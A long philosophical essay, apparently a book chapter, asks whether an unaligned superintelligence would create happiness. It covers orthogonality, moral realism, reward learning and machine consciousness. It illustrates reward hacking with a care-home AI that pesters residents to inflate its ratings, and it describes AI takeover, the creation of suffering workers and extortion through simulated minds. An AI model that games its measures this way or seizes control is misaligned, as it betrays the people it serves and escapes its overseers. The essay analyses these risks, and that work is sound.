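Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for fearing superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They accept both claims, each in its own sense, but deny that together they show AI could destroy humanity.

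Müller and Cannon's main example is a program that plays Go. Existing programs play better than any human and threaten nobody, because they cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that killing all humans has negative utility. They find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought but not the second. Humans easily put other things above winning, as when an adult lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game.

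The objection gives a hedonist some hope, since an AI able to take over the world could also reconsider its goals. But it does not show that the AI would choose happiness. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, which a superintelligence might accept.

Häggström replied that "able to think a thought" can mean able to consider it or able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it might not conclude that it does, because intelligence also helps an agent reject falsehoods. A cleverer agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then killing all humans has no negative utility so long as the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligent Go player would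 see this.

Häggström then considered defining "negative utility" independently of the AI's goal, as a fall in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The Go player could be completely certain that killing everyone would cause such a fall, but its goal is to win at Go, so it would have no reason to avoid causing one. A superintelligence could likewise know everything a hedonistic utilitarian believes about the consequences of its acts and still not be motivated to act on it.

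Dung makes the same distinction between understanding and motivation. A superintelligence might answer questions about what we ought to do, and write ethics papers, better than any human while wanting only paperclips. Dung considers an objection from the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If Railton is right, a developer might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that this concerns what the AI can recognise, not what it wants.

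There is also some historical evidence that intelligence and good values go together. In his summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But these people were all humans who had felt pain and affection and had grown up among others who taught them to care about people. Greater intelligence may well lead to better values in those who share all this, but an AI might share none of it.

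### What discovery would require

So far Häggström had assumed that "better" must mean better by the AI's own standard. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence might recognise them and change its goal. He thinks three things would have to be true for this to happen:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any such agent that learns it will act on it.

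Häggström calls the three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order, because philosophers dispute each of them. He doubts that all three hold, but he admits that if they do, most of his case for goal preservation fails. His answer to Lindenfors would also be circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable paperclip goal.

For the AI to aim at happiness, the true morality must also be hedonistic. If it were the Ten Commandments, one of Häggström's examples, the AI would obey those instead. A theory much closer to hedonistic utilitarianism could lead the AI almost as far from maximizing happiness. Bentham's Bulldog compares the total view with a critical-level view, on which adding a happy life improves the world only if that life goes better than some fixed level. If the way to get the most happiness is to create huge numbers of beings who are each only slightly happy,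 the best future on the critical-level view might have about 1% of the value possible on the total view.

The chance that an AI would discover hedonism and act on it is therefore a product of four factors:

$$P = P(R)\, P(L \mid R)\, P(M \mid R, L)\, P(H \mid R, L, M)$$

Here $R$ means that there is an objective morality, $L$ that the AI can learn it, $M$ that the AI would be moved by it, and $H$ that it is hedonistic. Someone unsure about all four might guess 0.65, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to about 0.035. A utilitarian who is certain that hedonism is objectively true sets $R$ and $H$ to 1, and if she keeps the other two guesses, she gets 0.27. But many people hold moral views without thinking them objectively true. A hedonist of this kind must set $R$ to zero, and so has no reason to expect a superintelligence to discover hedonism.

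The 0.65 figure comes from a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites. About 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some reason or motivation to do it. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who accept both is probably below 27%, the product of the two figures. A poll of philosophers is weak evidence about whether these views are true.

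The weakest assumption is that the AI would be motivated to produce happiness. Internalism seems to guarantee this motivation, and *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism. He asks us to consider an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who can explain exactly why cruelty is wrong but feels no inclination to avoid it. Internalists can accept that such people could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, since a sincere judgement would motivate him. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but they would have no reason to expect it to stop.

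Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. A hedonist needs a causal claim, that a mind which understood the value of happiness would start to pursue it. A theory of what counts as a moral judgement does not provide that claim.

### The case that pleasure is objectively good

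*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, defends the remaining requirement, that the true morality is hedonistic. It argues that pleasure is goodness, and that this is objectively true for every possible being, which would include an AI.

One of the essay's arguments is that introspection on our own experience reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good, and that no other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs. A process is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are likely to be true. Someone relaxing in a warm bath can tell directly that the experience is good, much as she can tell that it is warm. Her beliefs about honour or property come from other processes, such as upbringing and custom. If those processes are unreliable, a careful thinker should keep the belief about pleasure and drop the others.

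This argument applies well to a superintelligence, which would presumably be better than we are at judging which of its sources to trust and less attached to any particular custom. If it felt pleasure, it would have the same evidence for hedonism as everyone else.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects the idea that we can learn what matters by experiencing pleasure directly. In his view, pleasure is a natural thing like any other, and we detect it through introspection as we detect other things by other means. To find out whether pleasure is good, we would also need to know what "good" refers to, which we can't learn from how pleasure feels. An AI could therefore know exactly what its own pleasures are like without knowing whether they are good.

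A reader who commented on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* raised another difficulty for this argument. The reader has some sympathy for moral realism, but worries that an AI unable to feel pleasure or suffering would have no access to the moral facts. Such an AI could read many human reports that pleasure is good. But if the only reliable evidence comes from introspection, the AI would lack that evidence, so the argument applies only to a sentient AI.

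Other realists start from the idea that some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. His preference seems to be a mistake even if he reasons flawlessly about how to get what he wants. If a goal can be a mistake, perhaps a superintelligence would notice that pursuing paperclips is one too. This is probably the most intuitive argument that a superintelligence would discover which goals are worth pursuing, but a defender of the orthogonality thesis can agree with Parfit about the man. His indifference to Tuesdays doesn't make him worse at finding means to his ends, which is all that "intelligence" requires here. His preference will also cause him pain, whereas a machine that feels nothing would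 never suffer for pursuing paperclips.

*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* adds a claim about personal identity to moral realism. Some philosophers hold that there is only one subject of experience, who is everyone. A superintelligence that accepted this might regard another being's pain as its own. But this would motivate it to prevent that pain only if it already cared about its own pain, and a paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips.

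Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Häggström that we think of an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects, and ask where it could come to rest. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could come to rest almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, there is only one resting place, and if that place is hedonism, the AI would turn what matter it could into hedonium, matter arranged to yield the most pleasure. There might also be no resting place, or a limited number, each of which attracts the goals that start nearby. With a limited number, an AI's final values would depend heavily on the values it had when it began to reflect, which come from its training.

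### Learning from human data

Barnett expects AIs to begin with values fairly close to ours. Developers first train large AI models on enormous amounts of human data, from which the models acquire human concepts of good and bad. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argued that these concepts will probably strongly shape AIs' preferences. Even an AI that does not share its makers' aims would then want things similar to what people want. He sees little reason to expect anything as perverse as a love of paperclips. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that he would be as happy to give such AIs some control of the future as to give it to human children, who also may not share his exact values.

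Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, had questioned the comparison with children in a 2018 essay. He thought it was just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create. Optimists imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, but Christiano found it equally realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

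The example is a good one because corporations have human concepts. Everyone who works for a drinks company knows what happiness is, and its advertisers have probably studied it closely. The company still pursues profit, because its owners reward profit. Barnett concedes that an AI could pick up human concepts without acquiring human preferences. A corporation shows how this could happen, since its incentives determine its aims even though its staff understand human concepts.

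After the initial training on human data, AI companies also provide incentives through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Dung argues that the scoring rule determines the final goal of a system trained this way, at least if having a goal means showing a certain pattern of behaviour.

Suppose, though, that Barnett is right and AIs absorb human preferences along with human concepts. In the writing they learn from, people praise loyalty, revenge, profit and wild nature as well as happiness, and Barnett emphasises that few people are total utilitarians. An AI that copied human values faithfully would devote roughly the same share of resources to creating happiness as humans would. In the notation of the previous chapter, $q$ would be close to $w$. That would support indifference better than ignorance does, but only if the AI's values remained faithful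 to human ones through everything that happens after the first stage of training.

Researchers have begun to study what current models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes from a list of about 500, and fitted a scale of value to each model's answers. The larger and more capable the model, the better a single scale accounted for its choices. The models had some values that no developer would have intended. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

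These results count against the idea that models simply adopt the values people profess, since hardly anyone would defend such a ranking of lives. They are also fragile, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent cultural values often shifted with the format of the question. A forced choice can also mislead, because a model that has no preference between two lives must still pick one, and a slight bias towards one answer will then look like a preference. Even consistent answers to a questionnaire are compatible with Bentham's Bulldog's remark that current models lack preferences that are stable over time.

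Choices of this kind do not measure concern for happiness itself. A model that prefers to save more lives may value the lives, the happiness in them, or the sort of answer its trainers rewarded. To isolate happiness, an experimenter would need outcomes that differ only in how some being feels. For example, a model could choose between two futures for a flock of wild birds that no human will ever see. The birds live equally long and raise the same number of chicks in both, but in one they are in less pain. The experimenter would also need to know whether the model would give up something else it favours to reduce the birds' pain, and whether it would do so in its actions as well as its answers.

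### Giving an AI happiness as a goal

A designer who wants an AI to produce happiness could reward it for making people happy, rather than wait for it to discover hedonism or absorb it from books. But no instrument measures happiness, so she has to reward the AI for something she can measure, such as smiles, purchases or survey answers. An AI that learns to maximise this stand-in will produce happiness only as long as increasing the stand-in also makes people happier.

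Suppose a company runs a care home with an AI that decides how to spend ten hours of staff time each day. Every evening the residents rate their happiness, and the AI's reward is the total of their ratings. An hour of conversation raises the residents' happiness by 2 units and their ratings by 2 points. The staff could also spend an hour pestering residents about low scores. The residents dislike this, so it lowers their happiness by 1 unit, but they learn that high scores make the questions stop, and their ratings rise by 3 points. If $c$ is the number of hours spent on conversation and $p$ the number spent on pestering, the changes in the ratings $S$ and in happiness $H$ are

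$$S = 2c + 3p, \qquad H = 2c - p, \qquad c + p = 10$$

An AI that knows only about conversation will set $c = 10$, and the ratings and happiness will both rise by 20. The designer will conclude that her measure works. A more capable AI that discovers pestering will set $p = 10$. The ratings will rise by 30 instead of 20, but happiness will fall by 10.

If a superintelligence in charge of many galaxies aimed for the largest possible total of high happiness ratings, it would not need people to provide them. A simple program that reports perfect happiness takes far less energy to run than a mind that feels it, so the superintelligence could fill the universe with such reports without producing any happiness.

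Dung describes simpler versions of this failure in existing systems. AIs that learn to play video games often find a trick that earns points without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles forever. They can collect points better than any human without doing anything a player would recognise as winning. He takes this as evidence that skill and goals are independent in systems trained by reinforcement learning, though he leaves open whether any scoring rule at all could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

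A superintelligence would probably realise what its designer meant, but that knowledge would affect its behaviour no more than knowledge of human suffering affects the Go player's. The care-home AI's goal is high ratings, and learning that the ratings were supposed to track happiness would not change its goal to happiness. An AI whose goal was to do what its designer meant would act on that knowledge, but somebody would have to train it to have that goal, and would again need something to measure.

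The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to follow its instructions and didn't take them too literally. A hedonist who told an AI to maximise happiness, for example, would have to specify how a mild pleasure compares with a brief agony, and how an animal's pleasures compare with a machine's. Sidgwick could leave such comparisons rough because people were only going to use them roughly. If an AI used them to reorganise whole galaxies, a small error would cause a large loss of happiness.

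Bentham's Bulldog proposes that we instead build AIs that want to find out what is good and then pursue it. The proposal does not require that moral truths motivate every intelligent being, because the designers would give the AIs that motive. If there are moral truths, he expects these AIs to bring about something close to the best possible future. If there are none, he would have them act on a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection. In his example, half of those people accept the total view and the rest hold views that give less weight to creating happy lives. A hedonist could expect a lot of happiness in either case, though she would get the most only if hedonism were true.

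This proposal still needs a stand-in, because developers would have to train the AI to care about moral truth, which they can't measure directly either. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But an AI trained to do well by that test might learn to impress philosophers rather than to find the truth or care about it. Before AIs took over important decisions, he would want strong evidence that they had no hidden motives, and a period in which they handled less important decisions well. He also thinks it would be extremely bad to give a misaligned AI control of the world, because its values would be alien. So his reasons for optimism don't apply to an AI that takes control before anyone has established what its goals are.

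## Whether an AI with other goals would produce happiness anyway

An AI that pursues a goal other than happiness might still produce happiness as a by-product, just as a baker who works only for money makes customers happy. If the machines running an AI civilisation's mines, factories and probes enjoyed their work, the civilisation could contain an enormous amount of this by-product happiness.

For this to happen, the machines have to be sentient, their experience has to be pleasant on balance, and there has to be a great deal of it. Let $n$ be the number of machine minds, $s$ the share of them that feel anything, and $\bar{h}$ the average happiness of those that do, with suffering counted as negative. The total happiness they feel at any moment is

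$$B = n \, s \, \bar{h}$$

If $s$ is zero, $B$ is zero no matter how many machines there are. If $\bar{h}$ is negative, every extra sentient machine makes the future worse, so a vast AI civilisation would be worse than a small one.

### Barnett's case that AIs would be conscious

Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any mind that is complex enough. If he is right, it might be hard to build an AI civilisation without consciousness, whatever the AIs wanted. His best evidence is the octopus, which many people believe is conscious. The last ancestor octopuses shared with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, about 530 million years ago, and octopus and human brains inherited almost no structures from it in common. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it probably doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the human brain.

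Barnett also points out that most theories of consciousness explain it by how a mind processes information and give no special role to biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of whatever information the brain makes widely available for speech, reasoning and planning. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model, consciousness consists of many parallel processes that don't come together in any central place. A computer could in principle work in either of these ways. In his shortform posts, Barnett argued more generally that various physicalist views, on which the mind is entirely physical, should lead us to expect conscious AIs. He thinks AIs trained to act in complicated physical environments would face much the same pressures that made animals conscious.

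The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems, because octopuses and humans have a lot in common besides intelligence. Both evolved by natural selection, both must protect their bodies from harm, and both learn with the same brain that they act with. Shah made this last point in his exchange with Barnett. He accepted that consciousness might be a common result of biologically evolved intelligence, but pointed out that evolution worked under constraints that AI developers do not face. An animal has to think and learn in one place, and pleasure and pain may have evolved because they make that possible. Developers can do the learning separately, before anyone uses the AI. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, and called the number very made up. AIs could still easily turn out to be sentient, but we could not infer it from the octopus alone.

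Barnett told Shah that, for their purposes, being conscious was roughly equivalent to feeling pleasure and pain. This is a large assumption for a hedonist to make, because someone who stares at a grey wall can be conscious of it without enjoying it or minding it. A machine whose whole mental life was like that would be conscious, but its happiness would always be zero. Theories such as the global workspace theory try to explain why we are conscious of some information and not the rest, but they don't explain why some of it is painful.

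Barnett considered the objection that humans are certainly conscious while unaligned AIs might be, say, only 70% likely to be. He replied that AIs could make up for this by being more conscious than humans, or by producing more value per unit of matter, since engineers could design them to be compact and efficient. At 70%, they would have to produce about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as much happiness as humans from the same resources to make up the difference. The reply is fair, but the 70% is only the probability that the AIs are conscious, and a hedonist would need to multiply it by the chance that their experience is pleasant.

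### A workspace inside a language model

In his posts of 2024 and 2025, Barnett relied on what theories of consciousness imply about AIs in general. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that Anthropic's language model Claude contains something like the structure that global workspace theory describes.

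Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), explains what the researchers were looking for by describing two kinds of brain activity. As you read, your brain adjusts your posture and turns lines and curves into words without your noticing. You do have access to other brain activity, such as planning where to go shopping, and can describe the plan, change it and reason with it. Neuroscientists and philosophers sometimes call this second kind "consciously accessible".

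To look for an equivalent in Claude, the team built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how patterns of activity inside the model affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space, and MindBlog reports that it has all five properties they were looking for.

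The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache examined the claim. According to Anthropic's *External commentary* on the paper, they and the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux had developed and tested the version of the theory that inspired much of the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, in May and June 2026. They write that the team's report was still changing then, partly in response to their questions.

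This is better evidence than Barnett had, because it comes from inside an actual AI. But it concerns information that the model can report and use, and a hedonist wants to know whether any of that information feels good or bad. A model that is about to write a birthday card will have the concept of happiness ready to put into words, but that doesn't make the model happy.

The finding would be evidence of consciousness if having a global workspace were enough to make a system conscious. But global workspace theory is one of several rival theories, and scientists developed it to explain the brains of humans, who also have bodies to look after and can feel pain. Nobody knows whether a workspace would produce any experience without a body or the ability to feel pain. Language models are also trained to predict human writing, which is full of people reporting their thoughts and feelings, so they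 might well develop a structure for reporting things whether or not they felt anything.

Evidence from people could help separate awareness from feeling. Some patients who take morphine say they still notice their pain but no longer mind it. If neuroscientists found out exactly what changes in these patients' brains, they would know more about what makes pain unpleasant and could look for the same process in a machine. Without such knowledge, people tend to judge other minds by how closely they resemble their own.

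*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the EA Forum, proposes defining consciousness as similarity to one's own mind, and so valuing other beings' experiences by how human they are. A commenter replied that aliens who used this method and had never felt anything like human pain would see nothing wrong with torturing us. A hedonist should side with the commenter, because neutrality rules out giving a pleasure less weight merely because it is unlike ours. She can still treat similarity as evidence that a being has feelings at all. The commenter gave the example of rats that receive electrical brain stimulation. We can infer that they enjoy it because the chemical changes resemble those in a happy person's brain and because the rats try to get more. A machine might also try to get more of something, but it has no brain chemistry to compare with ours.

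### Reward in training and pleasure

An AI that gets high scores in reinforcement learning is not necessarily happy. The scores reinforce its behaviour, much as biscuits reinforce a dog's in training, but the AI may not feel them as pleasure. If high scores did feel good, an AI that succeeded in turning planets into paperclips would be very happy. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* illustrates the problem with treating reward as happiness by describing an electrical switch whose two positions are labelled "pleasure" and "pain", where the labels give nobody a reason to care which way the switch points.

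The way developers use the score gives a further reason for doubt. In one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer $a$, a separate program gives it a score $R$, and a training program then changes the model's internal settings $\theta$ by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the model would give the answer $a$, and $\alpha$ determines the size of the change. A positive score makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. The score goes to the training program after the model has finished its answer, whereas a dog rewarded with a biscuit tastes it. Shah pointed out that the model never receives the reward as an input, so he did not see how the model could experience it.

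A simple calculation shows that the sign of the reward cannot tell us whether training is pleasant or painful. Add the same number $c$ to every score. The average change in the settings grows by

$$\alpha \, c \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \alpha \, c \, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = 0$$

because the probabilities of all the possible answers always add up to 1. So a trainer who gives scores from −10 to 0 will, on average, push the model in exactly the same direction as one who gives scores from 0 to 10. If reward were pleasure, the first model would have been in pain throughout its training and the second would have enjoyed it, although nothing about how they learned was different. A hedonist needs a real zero point between pleasure and pain, but a trainer can put the zero of a scoring scale anywhere.

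Rewards might still cause an AI to have feelings. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and it produced animals that enjoy sugar and hate being burned, even though the number of descendants is not itself a feeling. Training could likewise produce an AI that feels pleasure, if pleasure helps it earn high scores. The pleasure would then be something inside the AI, and the score would only partly explain how it arose.

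To find out whether this has happened, researchers would have to identify an internal state that plays the same role as pleasure in animals. The state should make the AI seek more of whatever caused it, help the AI learn as it acts, and change the AI's choices when researchers strengthen or weaken the state. Current language models do learn something as they act, since they can pick up a new task from examples in a conversation without any change to their weights. But Shah found it very unclear what the equivalent of pleasure or pain would be in that process. Finding a state that met all these conditions would be much better evidence of happiness than a high score, though the state might still not feel like anything.

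### Why an indifferent AI might build workers that suffer

If AIs do have feelings, their lives might be unpleasant. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes how a superintelligence could create suffering on a vast scale without wanting to. To carry out its plans, it might build huge numbers of workers, either robots or programs without bodies, using whichever design worked best. Pain is widespread among animals because it guides their behaviour. An animal that burns itself pulls away and avoids fire afterwards. Since evolution arrived at pain, pain may be the simplest way to get this result, so a superintelligence might use it too.

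A person who ran such a workforce might be troubled by its suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that humans evolved to feel empathy, but the evolutionary reasons for this may not apply to a superintelligence that has no rivals and doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A superintelligence without empathy would have no reason to replace a painful design with a painless one unless the painless one also did more work.

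The workers might not have pleasures to make up for their pains. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, while positive emotions have much less specific effects. Fear makes us want to escape, and disgust makes us want to get rid of something. Joy makes us want to play, for example, and through play we gradually gain skills, strength and friends. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in control might have a use for workers that avoid damage, but little use for workers that make friends and acquire resources of their own. It might therefore build workers that feel fear and disgust but hardly any joy, in which case $\bar{h}$ would be negative.

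All this depends on what it takes to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that doesn't care about suffering will probably create a lot of it by accident. If suffering requires something more elaborate, such as a particular kind of self-model, it may be rare.

Sotala and Gloor also describe ways an AI could cause suffering outside its workforce. To study human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. It might simulate the history of life on Earth, including everything wild animals suffered, to estimate how common intelligent life is in the universe. It could also threaten to torture simulated minds to extort something from agents that care about them. Even a superintelligence that wanted the greatest total happiness might send out suffering workers to colonise space, if it thought that waiting to design painless ones would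 lose more happiness.

### Whether capable minds need pain

One commenter on Barnett's 2024 post doubted that pain would be much use to an AI, because a mind that can foresee how its actions will affect its survival should not need such a crude motive. Even people working very hard towards a goal mostly avoid pain rather than use it to motivate themselves. The commenter was less sure about fear and stress, which might be useful to intelligent minds and could be common in an AI civilisation.

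Humans offer some evidence against the idea that foresight can replace pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they understand that fire burns and bones break. They seem to have trouble paying constant attention to dangers that do not hurt. A machine might not have this problem, since a program could keep checking every joint for damage a thousand times a second. Engineers already build robots that stop when a sensor detects too much force, and few people think these robots feel pain.

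If intelligent machines would not need pain to avoid harm, because they understand the consequences of their actions, they probably would not need pleasure to pursue their goals either. The argument is therefore a reason to think machines are less likely to suffer, but also more likely to feel nothing. An optimist would need some reason to think that pleasure is more useful to a machine than pain.

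Economists and philosophers have discussed a similar question about emulated humans. Bostrom warned that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated humans to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's prediction relies on a coincidence between what the economy rewards and what is good for the workers. Emulated humans would at least begin with the human capacity for enjoyment, which a superintelligence could leave out if it designed its workers from scratch.

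Engineers could investigate part of this now, without knowing which machines feel. In animals, pain interrupts other activity, is hard to ignore, and often lasts well after an injury. They could build some robots with warning signals that have all these features and others with plain damage reports, then compare how well the robots perform. If the robots with plain reports did just as well, even in difficult and unfamiliar surroundings, an AI indifferent to happiness would have little reason to build anything that resembled pain. The same experiment with signals that resemble pleasure would show whether it had a reason to build workers that enjoy themselves.

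### Happy paperclip makers

Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who get satisfaction from every paperclip they make. He sees no contradiction in this, and compares them to a person who longs for a luxury wristwatch. To Barnett, a wristwatch seems no more worthwhile than a paperclip, but the person who gets one may be delighted. He argues that AIs might also pursue their goals because success feels good. If they did, their happiness would count just as much as that of people who enjoy watches.

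A hedonist who is neutral about where happiness comes from can't object to joy from making paperclips, and should prefer a galaxy of blissful paperclip makers to a galaxy of moderately contented humans. But the example assumes that the paperclip makers enjoy their work, which needs an explanation.

A paperclip maximiser would give its workers the capacity for pleasure only if doing so led to more paperclips. Suppose feelings use up some computing power, so that the AI can run either 100 workers without them or 95 with them. Each happy worker must then make at least 5.3% more paperclips than an unfeeling one to make up the difference. Happy workers might well do so, because pleasure can motivate useful behaviour, which is why animals evolved to enjoy eating. But if an unfeeling design worked just as well, the AI would switch to it, and all the happiness would disappear.

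The AI also has no reason to want many workers for their own sake, and each one uses iron and energy that could go into paperclips. Once it has turned a planet into paperclips, it needs only a few minds there to guard or maintain them, so a universe full of paperclips could contain very few workers.

Other goals would require more minds. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible might run computers across whole galaxies for billions of years. The commenter who discussed pain expected AIs to spend far more time producing than consuming, because production makes more production possible, while consumption only uses up resources. If so, most feelings in an AI civilisation would be about work. To estimate them, we would need to know how much thinking the AIs' goals require and whether the most efficient way to do that thinking involves pleasure.

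### Selfish AIs

AIs might also seek their own happiness. Barnett told Greenblatt that he had focused on consumption because its purpose is to satisfy the consumer's preferences, including the wish to be happy. With advanced technology, selfish agents might work as hard to make themselves happy as a utilitarian would to make others happy. Barnett thought that agents seeking happiness for themselves and those close to them would probably be the main creators of anything like hedonium.

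A selfish AI aims only at its own happiness, so anything it adds to the universe's total is a by-product. It would avoid the paperclip maker's main weakness as a source of happiness, because it would have a reason to keep its pleasures even if they did nothing for its work.

Greenblatt doubted that AIs would care about their own experiences. He thought current training methods were more likely to give them preferences for certain outcomes in the world. Because trainers can score an AI's behavior but not its feelings, a preference for its own pleasure would have to arise indirectly, as it did in animals. Researchers could test for such a preference if they first found a state they had independent grounds to think was pleasant for a model, then offered the model choices between entering that state and finishing a task.

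He also argued that purely selfish AIs would use the universe's resources badly. They would have no reason to create new beings, so there would be far fewer beings than an altruist would create. How much this matters depends on whether one mind can become happier without limit. Suppose the happiness of a mind that uses $c$ units of computing power is $\log_{10} c$, so that each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount. A single AI with $10^{30}$ units would have a happiness of

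$$\log_{10} 10^{30} = 30$$

If the AI divided the same computing power among $10^{29}$ minds with 10 units each, every mind would have a happiness of 1, and the total would be $10^{29}$. But if happiness increased in direct proportion to computing power, dividing it would not change the total, and one selfish AI could enjoy as much happiness as any number of small minds. Human happiness seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it, since nobody with a thousand times the average income is a thousand times as happy. A digital mind that could redesign itself might escape this limit.

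Greenblatt considered what a selfish AI would do if it thought hard about its own happiness. It might decide that it really cares about having as many good and varied experiences as possible, whether or not the same self has them all. It might then create vast numbers of copies of itself, each radically altered to feel good as efficiently as possible. Greenblatt thought this would amount to something like utilitarianism, so the AI could produce a great deal of happiness this way. But if it continued to care only about itself, he expected it to waste most of what it had.

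The number of selfish AIs also matters. Barnett suggested that a large population of unaligned AIs, each consuming fairly little, might be better for a utilitarian than a small population of very rich humans. Greenblatt was not convinced that there would be more AIs than humans, because that would depend on complicated details of what the AIs wanted. A single AI that seized control might not want any others to exist. If many AIs shared control and kept copying themselves to compete, the population could be enormous, but competition might also eliminate any that spent much time enjoying themselves.

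### The density argument

In the comments on his 2018 essay about unaligned AI, Christiano gave a more general reason to expect little happiness as a by-product. A reader had suggested studying consciousness to estimate how much experience different futures would contain and how pleasant it would be. Christiano replied that an AI's preferences seemed far more important than its experience. Even if an AI wanted certain things to exist, and those things happened to be conscious and have valuable experiences, he thought we would probably not get enough valuable experience to matter morally, "because no one is optimizing for it".

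Anyone who deliberately tries to produce something can choose the best materials and remove whatever gets in the way. When something arises only by accident, nobody does this, so most of the possible amount is never produced. For example, wheat may grow on a roadside where a lorry has spilled grain, but a farmer who wants wheat will get far more from the same area of land.

Greenblatt used the same reasoning to claim that deliberate effort gets far more value out of computing. He also expected economic production to use only a tiny fraction of available computing power, and only part of that fraction to support minds that matter morally.

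Suppose an AI worker runs a chip factory. It uses 1% of its computing for feelings and the rest for planning, and its usual mood is a mild contentment, a tenth as intense as the strongest pleasure a mind could feel. A mind built purely for pleasure could use nearly all its computing to feel the strongest pleasure all the time, so it would produce about 100 times 10, or 1,000 times, as much happiness per unit of computing. These numbers are invented, and the true ratio could be far higher or lower, but they show how two fairly modest differences multiply. The ratio greatly affects any comparison of total happiness in a human future and an AI future.

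An AI that aims at good experiences in general may still not produce much happiness. Greenblatt guessed that if two agents each tried to maximise good experiences by their own standards, one could easily get 100 times less value from the same amount of computing, judged by the other's standards. A hedonist judges experiences only by how pleasant they are. An AI that wanted its descendants to have rich and surprising experiences might create much less pleasure than one that wanted them to enjoy themselves.

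Barnett's remark about compact, efficient AIs does not answer the density argument. Better hardware would let a factory's computers support more happiness than human brains of the same size, but it would increase the happiness of a mind built for pleasure by about the same factor, so the gap between them would remain. A better reply is that nobody knows whether a mind built purely for pleasure is possible. Perhaps intense pleasure requires most of an ordinary mind, including memories, expectations and something to be pleased about. If so, a happy factory worker may be fairly close to the most efficient design, and the ratio between the two would be nearer to 2 than to 1,000. That depends mainly on how much of a brain's activity its pleasures require, which neuroscientists can investigate in people and animals long before anyone builds a digital mind.

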